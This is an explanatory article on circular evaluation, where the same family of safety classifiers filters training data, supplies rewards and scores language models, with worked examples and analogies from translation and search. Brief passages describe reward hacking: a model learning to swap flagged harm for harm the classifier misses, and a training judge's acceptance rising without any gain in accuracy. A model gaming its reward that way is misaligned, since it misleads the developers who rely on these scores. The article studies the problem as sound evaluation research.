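# When one family of safety classifiers filters training data, supplies rewards and scores evaluations

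## Safety classifiers and the jobs they are given

A safety classifier is a model that scores text or images for harmful content. Online platforms used these classifiers to moderate comments. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have since used them for three more tasks: removing harmful material from training data, rewarding the language model for harmless output during training, and measuring how much harmful output the finished model produces.

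Some developers use the same safety classifier, or closely related ones, for more than one job. Classifiers that share a base model, training data, a source of labels or a definition of harm make up a classifier family. The risk of such reuse is that a kind of harmful text the classifier does not recognise stays in the training data, receives a good reward and goes uncounted in the final score. However, human raters have found at least some models trained this way less toxic than before, so the measured improvement is not always an artefact of the scoring.

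### From a text to a verdict

Developers usually make a classifier by training a general language model further on labeled examples, such as comments that people have marked as toxic or not toxic. To score a new text, the model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), runs them through its layers and produces one number for each label, which a final function converts to a value between 0 and 1. Detoxify, an open-source classifier from the company Unitary, works this way. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used a version that was built on RoBERTa, a 124-million-parameter language model, and trained on a public dataset from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google.

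Jigsaw also runs the best-known classifier, Perspective API, a free online service that has returned toxicity scores since 2017. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) report in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* that it was trained on millions of examples from several online platforms, which human annotators labelled for toxicity. Jigsaw documented only part of the architecture and did not disclose who the annotators were. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Detoxify inherited this definition because it was trained on Jigsaw's datasets. The two classifiers therefore belong to one family, although they come from different organisations.

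Newer classifiers are mostly guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. A guard model typically receives the policy together with the text and generates its verdict in words. Llama Guard, which Meta built on its own Llama language models, is a common choice. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) prints the prompt for Llama Guard's third version, which lists 14 categories of unsafe content, from violent crimes to abuse of a code interpreter, followed by the conversation to check. WildGuard, a guard model with seven billion parameters, separately labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the assistant refused, according to *CourtGuard* (2026). Separating refusal from harm matters because a response can open with a refusal and then supply the harmful material.

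The guard model Qwen3Guard gets both its base model and many of its training labels from one developer's family of language models. Qwen (2025), the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, built it on the Qwen3 language models and trained it on more than 1.19 million examples, some with human labels and some synthetic. For the unlabelled examples, the team chose labels by a vote among several larger Qwen models, and the results agreed well with a small set of human annotations.

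A score of 0.7 usually means something looser than a 70% chance that a text is harmful. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real corpus. To get a yes-or-no verdict, the user sets a threshold and flags everything above it. In many papers, researchers chose 0.7 or some other threshold ad hoc, and often did not report it. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

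Qwen3Guard lets the user choose where to draw the line between safe and unsafe. Its middle label, "controversial", can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Qwen measured both modes with F1, a score out of 100 that combines how much harmful content a classifier catches with how often its flags are right. On ToxicChat, a test set with permissive labels, the four-billion-parameter version scored 69.5 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, whose labels follow a stricter policy, the same model did better in strict mode, scoring 90.8 against 76.3 in loose mode. The better mode therefore depended on whose definition of harm the test labels followed.

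Four counts describe how a classifier performs at a given threshold. Suppose that a language model writes 1,000 responses, of which 100 are truly harmful:

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 72 | 45 | 117 |
| Classifier passes | 28 | 855 | 883 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 28 harmful responses that the classifier passes as safe are misses, or false negatives. The 45 harmless responses that it flags are false alarms, or false positives. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 72 of 100, or 72%.

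The counts are invented, but the recall is realistic. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that WildGuard's recall on a group of public benchmarks is 72.31% for harmful responses and 90.46% for harmful requests. Other summary figures can make the same performance look better. The classifier in the table is right 92.7% of the time because most responses are harmless and easy to classify. Its estimated rate of harm, 11.7%, is close to the true 10% only because the 45 false alarms roughly offset the 28 misses. Someone who reads only the 117 flagged responses will find all the false alarms but none of the misses.

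### What each job changes in the model

To filter training data, the developer runs a classifier over a collection of text, drops what it flags and trains the model on the rest. In their filtering experiment, Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify to score each document sentence by sentence. They discarded documents whose average score failed a cutoff, then trained on the remaining ones several times to keep the total amount of training the same. Each miss by the classifier leaves a harmful document in the training data, and each false alarm removes a harmless one.

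Developers also filter much smaller sets of examples late in training, when they teach a model how to respond to users. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had a reasoning model answer harmful prompts with an added instruction to refuse, and benign prompts without it. They then fine-tuned the model only on those of its answers that Llama Guard 3 classified as safe. A single miss matters more here than in a web-scale corpus, because every example that gets through serves as a demonstration of good behaviour.

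A reward acts on the model's own writing. The model produces a text, the classifier scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that texts with good scores become more likely. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used Perspective in this way to make GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, less toxic. Their method repeats a cycle:

1. The current model writes continuations for a set of prompts, and Perspective scores them.
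2. The procedure sorts all the texts collected so far by score and divides them into five equal groups, each with its own marker.
3. The model trains on texts from every group with the marker in front, so that it learns what the best-scoring group looks like. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the original model.
4. The next round of writing starts from the marker of the best group.

Other teams changed how often the reward arrives. Wu and colleagues called Perspective after every sentence instead of once at the end. If P stands for Perspective's toxicity score, the reward for sentence number *j* was

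P(sentences 1 to *j* − 1) − P(sentences 1 to *j*),

which is positive when the new sentence lowers the toxicity of the whole and negative when it raises it. Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, kept a single reward of 1 − P at the end of the text and added smaller rewards along the way, which came from a second language model that pointed out toxic passages.

In all these variants, the reward shifts the model toward producing text that the classifier scores well. Harmful text that the classifier misses earns the same reward as harmless text. The effect can also build up, because the model keeps producing new text for the classifier to score, whereas a filter usually processes a fixed collection once.

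Korbak and colleagues use a method between filtering and rewarding, which they call conditional training. It keeps the toxic text in the data but puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each sentence, based on its Detoxify score. After training, the model generates text starting from the "good" marker. In their experiments, this gave a better balance between low toxicity and general ability than filtering did.

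Scoring an evaluation does not change the model's parameters. The developer collects responses to a set of test prompts, runs the classifier over them and reports a summary. The standard prompts for toxicity long came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence openings from the web that tend to draw toxic continuations. Researchers typically sampled 25 continuations for each prompt, took the highest toxicity score among them and reported the average of these scores across prompts. They also reported the share of prompts for which at least one continuation counted as toxic. Evaluations that use guard models usually report the share of responses that the guard model flags.

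An evaluation score can still affect the final model, because developers train several versions and keep the one with the best results. Korbak and colleagues chose some of their training settings partly by the Detoxify scores of the text the resulting models generated, so they used the classifier to help select the model as well as to train and grade it.

### How common the reuse is

In the broadest count, Hartmann and colleagues searched the literature systematically and found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen of these critique the tool, and the researchers labeled each of the other 223 by its main use. Of those, 83 used Perspective as a baseline for comparison with other classifiers, and 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussions for social science. The rest used it in language model development, with 29 filtering training data (Welbl and colleagues in 2021, for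 example) and 61 evaluating language models.

These numbers show that Perspective was used for both jobs across the field, but not how many papers used it for both at once, because each paper could have only one label.

Hartmann and colleagues describe the result as a loop with three steps. Researchers first used Perspective scores as training labels, both for datasets of toxic speech and for methods that steer a language model's output. They then evaluated the models trained on those labels against Perspective, either directly or through benchmarks labelled with it. Finally, they used Perspective to grade language models built from its own labels. The last two steps overlap a good deal. This is a position paper, and Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their case for a self-reinforcing loop rests on qualitative evidence and the literature search, not on a measurement of how far scores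 moved.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain in service until 31 December 2026, and users will get no direct help in moving to another tool. Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. After that date, nobody will be able to score new texts with Perspective, or recheck old results unless someone has archived the scores.

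Individual papers give firmer evidence of reuse than the survey, and they show that classifiers other than Perspective were reused too. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce toxic output in Singlish, the English creole of Singapore. Their classifier was LionGuard, which was made for Singlish. They wrote 21 templates for turning forum comments into prompts and had the original model respond to those prompts. They dropped ten templates from the harmless part of the training data because too many responses to harmless comments scored high on LionGuard. After training, they also used LionGuard to judge responses to the Singlish test prompts. The share of unsafe prompts that drew a toxic response fell from 50.5% to 8.7% for their main model, a drop of about 83% (the abstract has 99%). On ToxiGen, a test set about minority groups, which they scored with a different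 classifier, the toxicity rate fell from 19.5% to 5.9%.

*GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) uses a guard model in much the same way, to help a model keep its safety training when a developer fine-tunes it on something unrelated, such as mathematics problems. The model writes its own safety examples, which are mixed into the fine-tuning data at a share of 10%. A guard model first checks these examples for unsafe answers, and the procedure rewrites those into safe ones. The paper measures success as the share of test responses that WildGuard flags. For Llama 3, that share averaged 0.58% with the added examples and 6.28% without them. The main text does not name the guard model that finds the answers to rewrite, but an appendix indicates that WildGuard was used across the experiments. If so, an unsafe answer that WildGuard misses goes into the training data as an example of how to respond,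 and WildGuard is likely to miss similar answers in the test too.

The table sets these pipelines beside the older ones.

| Work | Selecting or filtering data | Reward or training signal | Scoring harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, 2022 | None | Perspective | Perspective, human raters |
| Korbak and colleagues, 2023 | Detoxify, in one experiment | Detoxify, in the others | Detoxify |
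| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | None | Perspective | Perspective (misprinted as "PERPLEXITY API") |
| Cao and colleagues, 2024 | None | Perspective and a language model critic | Perspective |
| Lim and colleagues, 2025 | LionGuard, for prompt templates | None | LionGuard; another classifier on ToxiGen |
| Fang and colleagues, 2026 | WildGuard, to find answers to rewrite | None | WildGuard |

The entry for Wu and colleagues relies on an inference that they used the Perspective API. Their paper calls the scorer the "PERPLEXITY API", but it follows earlier work that used Perspective, and perplexity is a different measure in the same results table.

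The four papers up to 2024 are dated. Their experiments mostly used GPT-2 or models of similar design, and toxicity classifiers that guard models have largely replaced. They show how openly researchers reused a classifier. Korbak and colleagues state that they graded the models with the same scorers that had served as reward functions, and report that the average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditional training. Lu and colleagues used human raters as well as a classifier, Perspective. According to Perspective, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 52% for GPT-2 and 3.5% for the trained model. Human raters, who compared single texts in pairs, found the trained model's text less toxic in 21% of cases and GPT-2's in 7%. The two measures are too different to compare numerically, but both suggest that the trained model is less toxic.

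Where the six pipelines reuse a classifier on a single model, it does two jobs, one of which is always evaluation. None uses one classifier for all three jobs. Korbak and colleagues come closest, but they tested filtering and reward-guided training as alternatives, on separate models.

### Why teams reuse a classifier

The most obvious reason is cost. Perspective was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and let researchers apply for larger quotas. Human labels are expensive at the scale of these evaluations. The Quark study used 10,000 test prompts with 25 continuations each, or 250,000 texts per model, which would cost $25,000 to label at ten cents each. Wu and colleagues paid annotators $1.65 per example for a harder task, labelling long answers to factual questions. Once a team has a classifier in its training code, using it again for evaluation costs almost nothing.

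Researchers also want to compare their results with earlier ones. Lu and colleagues took most of the baseline figures in their toxicity results from a 2021 paper on a method called DExperts, which they could do only because they used the same prompts and the same scorer. Two years later, Cao and colleagues tested on the same 10,000 prompts, again with Perspective. A team that switched to a better classifier would have had to rerun every earlier method. Hartmann and colleagues see this as a network effect, in which each paper that used Perspective gave later researchers a reason to use it too, whether or not it was the most valid tool available. But the results were less comparable than they seemed, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without announcing every change.

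The best argument for reuse is that it keeps the policy consistent, since classifiers disagree widely about what counts as unsafe. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, ran four safety classifiers on the same 7.94 million training images. LlavaGuard flagged 1.21% of them, ShieldGemma 1.72%, the safety checker of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.43%, and Llama Guard 3 12.76%. A developer who filtered with LlavaGuard and evaluated with Llama Guard 3 could get a poor score even if the filter had worked as intended. Some of the gap would come from LlavaGuard's misses and some from Llama Guard's false alarms or broader definition of harm, but the percentages alone don't show how much each contributes.

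Using a single classifier removes that ambiguity. *AUDITPLAN* (2026) has a language model rate safety risk from 0 to 10, and keeps the rating prompt and thresholds fixed across training and evaluation so that comparisons reflect changes in the model rather than "evaluator drift". This is sound experimental practice, because a difference between two scores means little if the scoring method changed between them. But a fixed method protects only against errors that vary. If the classifier consistently misses a kind of harm, that harm will be missing from both the reward and the final score, and the comparison will not reveal the error.

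## Circular evaluation, in which a classifier grades what it helped to shape

Machine translation offers a clear statement of this problem, because researchers there use automatic metrics both to build translation systems and to score them. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call it metric interference and define it with a short piece of notation. An ordinary evaluation computes

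q = M(x, h(x), r),

where x is the input, h(x) is the model's output, r is a reference answer, and M is the metric that turns the three into a quality score q. If M, or a related metric M′, has influenced the model, the output depends on the metric as well as on the input:

q = M(x, h(x; M′), r).

Circular evaluation means scoring a model with a classifier that helped to shape it, or with a relative of that classifier. The score then depends partly on the metric itself. The same formulation applies to safety classifiers, but without the reference term r, because they need no reference answer. Here x is a prompt, h(x; M′) is a response from a model that M′ helped to shape, and M is the classifier that scores the response.

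Pombal and colleagues distinguish two ways a metric can influence the outputs it later scores. Influence is direct when the metric chooses among finished outputs, for example when a model writes 20 responses and a classifier picks the one to show. It is indirect when the metric M acts through the model's weights θ, so that the output becomes h(x; θ(M)). Filtering training data and supplying a reward are both indirect. Choosing between trained versions of a model falls between the two, because the classifier selects a whole set of weights rather than a single response. They expected direct influence to distort scores more, and their experiments found that it did.

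### How it differs from similar problems

New test questions do not solve circular evaluation, because developers are still reusing the classifier, and its errors carry over to any prompt. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) examined a search evaluation that used a new collection and fresh queries, and still found inflated scores once search systems adopted the tool that graded them. New questions do solve test-set contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the questions it later faces in a test. Fresh data also solves what statisticians call "double dipping", which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* explains as using the same data to pick out a subgroup and then to test it.

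A classifier can also be inaccurate without any circularity. Epidemiologists face this problem when they compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people using tests that miss some infections. If a test raises no false alarms and misses the same share of infections in both groups, both infection rates are too low by the same factor and their ratio is still correct. Eusebi, Speybroeck and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, simulated studies of 10,000 people. With no false alarms and equal recall, the median estimate of the odds ratio, their measure of the vaccine's effect, was 1% to 3% above the true value. When recall was 92.5% among the vaccinated and 97.5% among the unvaccinated, the estimate was 4% too low, which made the vaccine look more effective than it was. Circular evaluation can create the same imbalance,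 because shaping a model with a classifier can lower the classifier's recall on that model while leaving its recall on the original model unchanged.

False alarms push the other way. Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, give a formula for a test whose recall and false-alarm rate are the same in both groups:

observed ratio = true ratio + (1 − true ratio) / (1 + R(L − 1)).

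Here R is the true rate in the comparison group and L is recall divided by the false-alarm rate. Suppose a classifier catches 72% of harmful responses and flags 5% of harmless ones, so that L is 14.4, and a model produces harmful responses 10% of the time. If training halves that rate, the observed ratio is 0.71, which is a fall of only 29% instead of 50%. Ordinary inaccuracy of this kind hides part of an improvement, while circularity tends to exaggerate it, and a real pipeline can have both errors at once.

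Language models that serve as judges tend to overrate their own writing. Perspective and Detoxify write nothing, so they cannot have this bias, but either can grade a model that it helped to shape. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a closer parallel in *Preference Leakage*, where a judge overrates a model because the judge or a related model wrote its training data. They trained two smaller models, from the Mistral and Qwen families, on answers by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, and had the same three models judge the results. They then measured how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average that a pair of judges gave that student. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the excess was 23.6% with the Mistral students and 27.9% with the Qwen students. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, it was close to zero, so the bias is common but not universal. A safety classifier, by contrast, influences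 a model by selecting or scoring text that something else wrote.

### The argument in numbers

The case against circular evaluation rests on three premises:

1. The classifier errs systematically, so it misses certain kinds of harmful text again and again.
2. Training removes the harm that the classifier flags faster than the harm that it misses.
3. The evaluator misses the same kinds of text as the classifier used in training.

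If all three hold, the score overstates the gain.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses, of which 200 are harmful. The classifier flags 160 of these, misses 40, and raises no false alarms. Call the 160 visible harm and the 40 hidden harm. Training with this classifier then removes 90% of the visible harm and none of the hidden harm, so 1,000 new responses include 16 with visible harm and 40 with hidden harm. The table shows what different evaluators would report.

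| | Before training | After training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate of harm | 20.0% | 5.6% | 72% |
| Same classifier | 16.0% | 1.6% | 90% |
| Relative that also catches 10 of the hidden 40 | 17.0% | 2.6% | 85% |
| Independent evaluator with 80% recall | 16.0% | 4.5% | 72% |

The model has improved a great deal, but it produces three and a half times as many harmful responses as the classifier detects. The classifier hasn't changed, but its recall has fallen from 80% to 29% because 40 of the 56 remaining harmful responses are of the kind it misses. A developer who looked up its recall on a public benchmark would still find 80%.

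The independent evaluator misses a fifth of the harm, as the original classifier did at the start. But it misses the same share of visible and hidden harm, so it measures the proportional improvement correctly even though both its rates are too low. The related classifier catches a quarter of the hidden harm, and its measured rate is still less than half the true rate.

A short formula shows how much each premise matters. Let s be the classifier's original recall, v the fall in visible harm and u the fall in hidden harm. The classifier reports a fall of v, while the true fall is sv + (1 − s)u. The overstatement is therefore

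(1 − s)(v − u),

or 0.2 × 0.9 = 18 percentage points in the example. It vanishes if the classifier misses nothing, or if training reduces both kinds of harm equally. If hidden harm had fallen by half, the true reduction would have been 82% and the overstatement 8 points.

### How far the premises hold

Machine translation provides an example of systematic error. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) had language models write up to 1,024 candidate translations and kept the one that scored highest on CometKiwi, a metric that estimates quality without a reference translation. When a model was asked to translate one English sentence into Icelandic, a single attempt produced garbled Icelandic and scored 0.30, while the best of 1,024 scored 0.80 but was almost entirely in Chinese. The researchers also found severe mixing of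 languages in other Icelandic output, which the metric did not penalise. Safety classifiers have uneven recall too. WildGuard, for instance, catches a much larger share of harmful requests than of harmful responses.

Direct influence, where the classifier chooses among finished outputs, can inflate a score even without systematic error. If its scores contain only random errors, picking the best-scoring of 20 responses favours those whose errors happened to raise their scores, and reporting the same score afterwards includes that error in the result. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this regressional Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and notes that it needs only an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. Indirect influence, through filtering and rewards, does require systematic error, because a model cannot learn errors that follow no pattern, and on new prompts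 they would largely average out.

Whether training removes visible harm faster than hidden harm depends on what the model learns. Neither a filter nor a reward acts directly on hidden harm, which the classifier misses, but a model that learns to avoid open insults may also write fewer veiled ones. The human ratings of the Quark model suggest this can happen, since people, who need not share Perspective's errors, also found its text less toxic. Training can also increase hidden harm if the model replaces text that the classifier flags with harmful text that the classifier misses. Outside safety, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that a training judge's acceptance rate for answers to unseen problems rose from 0.57 to 0.91 with no detectable rise in the accuracy of those answers.

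The premise about shared misses is true by definition if a developer uses the same classifier with the same threshold. If the classifiers are only related, the premise has to be tested. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested it on re-rankers, which are models that reorder search results. Eight re-rankers from three families graded search systems built on each of the eight. They gave the highest scores to systems built on themselves, then to those built on members of the same family, then to the rest.

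Several teams have checked their results with a judge from another family, and these checks are kinder to reuse:

- *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used one version of Claude both to supply training rewards and to score the harmfulness of answers. A DeepSeek model re-scored 300 requests and agreed closely with the first judge (a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The comparisons between models came out the same.
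- In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the gain from better prompts was 0.069 with the original judge family and 0.129 with an outside judge, the opposite of what circularity predicts. The check covered only 12 tasks.
- *Autorubric* (2026) found a gain of 0.039 with the judge that had supplied the rewards and 0.023 with a different one. The second judge graded freshly written responses, and its result was statistically inconclusive, so the difference may have nothing to do with circularity.

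These results make it unlikely that the gains in the first two cases are an artifact of classifier reuse. They are weaker evidence about hidden harm, because if both judges miss a rare kind of harmful answer, their agreement on a few hundred answers will still be high.

### What happened in machine translation

Pombal and colleagues tested both routes of influence using translation between English and German and between English and Chinese, in both directions. They scored the results with nine metrics, seven of which are neural networks: COMET, BLEURT, CometKiwi, and two versions each of xCOMET and MetricX, one that reads a reference translation and one that does not. The other two, BLEU and chrF, are lexical metrics, which count overlapping words or characters between the output and a reference.

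For the filtering experiment, they trained versions of Gemma, a small language model from Google, on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. One version received a random sample. The others received the examples that CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX scored highest without using a reference translation. Even the two most similar metric-selected sets shared only about 3% of their combined examples. The models scored as follows on English-to-Chinese translation.

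| Training data | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 21.70 |
| Best by CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 26.16 |
| Best by xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 24.16 |
| Best by MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 23.07 |

Each of the three metrics gave its highest score to the model trained on data it had selected, so a researcher could make any of the three models the winner by choosing the metric. The reference-based versions of xCOMET and MetricX had not selected any data, but they favoured the same models as the versions that had. The advantage was small, however. Each metric's margin for its own model over the runner-up was less than a fifth of that model's lead over the model trained on random data.

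The pattern was also weaker in the other three directions than the paper's summary suggests. There, the model trained on data selected by CometKiwi ranked first on almost every metric, including the versions of xCOMET and MetricX that had selected the other models' training data. So using a metric to select training data did not guarantee the best result on that metric. The simplest explanation is that CometKiwi selected better data.

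The decoding experiment left the model's weights alone. Tower, a translation model with seven billion parameters, wrote 20 candidates for each sentence, and a metric selected one through minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate that agrees best with the others according to the metric. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model writes one translation by taking the most probable next token at each step. These are the scores for English to Chinese:

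| Translation chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 |

Again each metric favoured its own choices, but this time the metrics gave conflicting results on whether the translations had improved. Scores on CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, which were not used in the selection, improved with both neural metrics' choices, while BLEU and chrF scores clearly fell. The gap widened when the number of candidates rose from 20 to 50, with COMET's gain on its own choices growing from 1.16 points to 1.50. The same pattern appeared with language model judges in Chinese-to-English translation. When a judge called Prometheus 2 chose the translations, the average mark it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

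Falling BLEU and chrF scores do not prove that translations got worse, because a good translation can use different words from the reference. So Pombal and colleagues looked at individual sentences. They first compared a large and a small Tower model, both with greedy decoding, so that no metric had influenced either. COMET and chrF scores moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When the researchers used COMET to choose the translations, that share fell to about 63%, and in roughly a third of sentences COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost two points on average. Ordinarily, a gain of that size would mean that people preferred the new system about 95% of the time. Choosing translations with BLEURT, which correlates strongly with COMET, distorted COMET's scores in a similar way, though less.

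The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition judged by people. In 2024, a Tower system that used COMET to choose its output came first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to the human judges. For English to Chinese, Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion between COMET and human scores as they had found between COMET and chrF. Switching to another single metric did not help. On a measure of how well a metric reproduces human rankings of this system against its rivals, COMET scored 0.828, MetricX 0.822 and xCOMET 0.820, so they propose a statistical correction instead.

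The competition's organisers now warn of this problem. *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024) states that systems that used COMET or MetricX in training will get artificially higher scores. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, gave a similar warning about systems that use metrics to re-rank their output, and said that human evaluation would supersede the automatic ranking.

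Distortion was stronger for decoding than for filtering, as one would expect. In decoding, the metric is applied to the same sentence that it later scores, whereas in filtering the model has to learn the metric's errors from examples and reproduce them on new sentences. The two experiments also used different models and mostly different metrics, so they do not measure how much stronger the distortion is in decoding. The results do not carry over directly to safety filtering either. The translation filters kept fewer than one example in a hundred, whereas a safety filter usually removes only a small part of the data, so its errors have less influence on what remains.

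### Right direction, wrong size

The filtering results are also the best evidence against the argument. For English to Chinese, filtering beat random data in 25 of 27 comparisons, which covered three filtered models and nine metrics. When CometKiwi selected the data, scores improved on all nine metrics in all four directions, including on BLEU and chrF, which work quite differently from the neural metrics. CometKiwi's errors alone are unlikely to have raised all of these scores. Nobody collected human ratings of these models, but the improvement is probably real even if CometKiwi's scores overstate it.

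Filtering did not always help, and where it failed, the filter's own score often fell too. For German to English, the models trained on xCOMET's and MetricX's selections each did worse than the random baseline on eight of the nine metrics, including the version of the metric that had selected their data. For English to German, however, the model trained on xCOMET's selections scored higher on xCOMET but lower on five of the nine metrics, including CometKiwi and both lexical ones.

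Clarke and Dietz had human ratings, so they could check separately whether search systems improved and by how much. Their data came from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, where organisers had used a tool called UMBRELA to grade how relevant each passage was to a query. Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if all 75 competing systems also used UMBRELA's grades to reorder their results. Human judges found that the reordering consistently improved the systems. However, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 when evaluated with UMBRELA's grades, and only 0.68 to 0.72 when evaluated with human ratings.

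The automatic ranking of the systems also agreed less with the human ranking. Clarke and Dietz measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Tau dropped from about 0.84 to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and was −0.40 among the top five, though the top-five figure is uncertain because people had judged only 27 queries. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls such an evaluation invalid. That is fair if the purpose is to find the best system, but the simulation also shows that a tool can improve systems while losing its ability to rank them.

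In the 1,000-response example, the measured direction of change would be wrong only if hidden harm grew from 40 responses to more than 184, enough to outweigh the fall in visible harm. That much growth is unlikely when the classifier starts with good recall and training changes the model only moderately, but it becomes more likely when recall is poor or the optimisation is intense.

Tan and colleagues saw both outcomes with the same metric and procedure. For English to Japanese, four bilingual annotators rated 50 passages per model. Choosing the best of 1,024 candidates raised the smallest model's average rating from 45.7 to 62.2 and the largest model's from 69.4 to 74.6. For Icelandic, every neural metric rose steadily with the number of candidates, while chrF++, a variant of chrF, fell for all but the largest model. The smaller models wrote poor Icelandic, so a larger pool was more likely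 to contain a mixed-language sentence that CometKiwi overrated.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) explains mathematically how the same kind of selection can help or harm. It treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, selecting for a high measured score still tends to help, though less than the score suggests. If very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, a higher score can go with a worse result among the items that score highest. A score of 0.80 as Icelandic for a Chinese sentence is one of these large errors. A safety classifier with a similar blind spot could mislead a developer about whether a change made a model better or worse, provided that the model can produce outputs that fall in the blind spot.

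### When the classifier is the policy

A developer could reject the argument by defining "unsafe" as whatever Llama Guard 3 flags. The 40 hidden responses in the example would then count as safe, and the classifier's 1.6% would be the true rate of harm.

For some purposes, the classifier's own verdicts are the right measure. A company that plans to block responses with Llama Guard, for example, may want to know how often its users will see a refusal. It can find out only from Llama Guard's verdicts, and the classifier's role in shaping the model does not bias the count.

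The score then no longer supports a claim about harm in any wider sense. It also becomes a poor basis for comparing models, because anyone can raise it by using the classifier more heavily. Clarke and Dietz make this point about search, where sorting results by UMBRELA's grades is optimal by construction if those grades define relevance. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) goes further and says that the score from a rubric used in training is guaranteed to rise and is uninformative by itself. The study therefore also had two outside judges grade the answers, and the gains persisted. "Guaranteed" is too strong for filtering, since the xCOMET and MetricX models did worse on their own metrics in translation from German. A classifier's score can therefore at least reveal when training has failed by that classifier's own measure.

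Few people treat an evaluator as the definition of safety once they find something wrong with it. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) audits a safety leaderboard for models that control robots. In the released version of the evaluator, the penalty for unsafe behaviour rose with success at the task, which made capable models look dangerous. This counts as a defect only if safety is something other than what the evaluator scores. The maintainers later revised the evaluator, but 26 of the 30 leaderboard entries still lack scores from the new version. The same test found no misjudgements in the revised version, but the audit does not call it a validated measure of safety, because nobody had compared either version with human judgements.

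Safety classifiers are in the same position. Llama Guard's prompt describes its 14 categories, so a person can compare a response the classifier passed with the description of violent crimes and conclude that the classifier was wrong. The written policy defines harm, and the classifier can make mistakes in applying it. On that view, the 40 hidden responses count as harmful again, and the 1.6% is an underestimate.

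## Shared errors and why related classifiers make them

A developer who doubts one classifier's score can run a second classifier over the same responses. The second one adds less the more its mistakes overlap with those of the first. Two classifiers that each catch 90% of harmful responses will together catch 99% if their errors are independent, but only 90% if they miss the same ones.

### How often two classifiers miss the same item

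For a set of truly harmful responses, let E₁ be 1 for each response the first classifier misses and 0 for each it catches, and let E₂ be defined the same way for the second classifier. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the miss rates p₁ and p₂, each equal to one minus that classifier's recall. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both classifiers miss, so its average is the rate of shared misses.

The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It also equals the error correlation r times the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Setting the two expressions equal gives

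rate of shared misses = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap from errors that tend to fall on the same items. If each classifier has a miss rate of 10%, the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%. The share of harmful responses that both classifiers miss is therefore 1% if their errors are independent and 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5. The same formula gives the rate of shared false alarms when applied to harmless responses.

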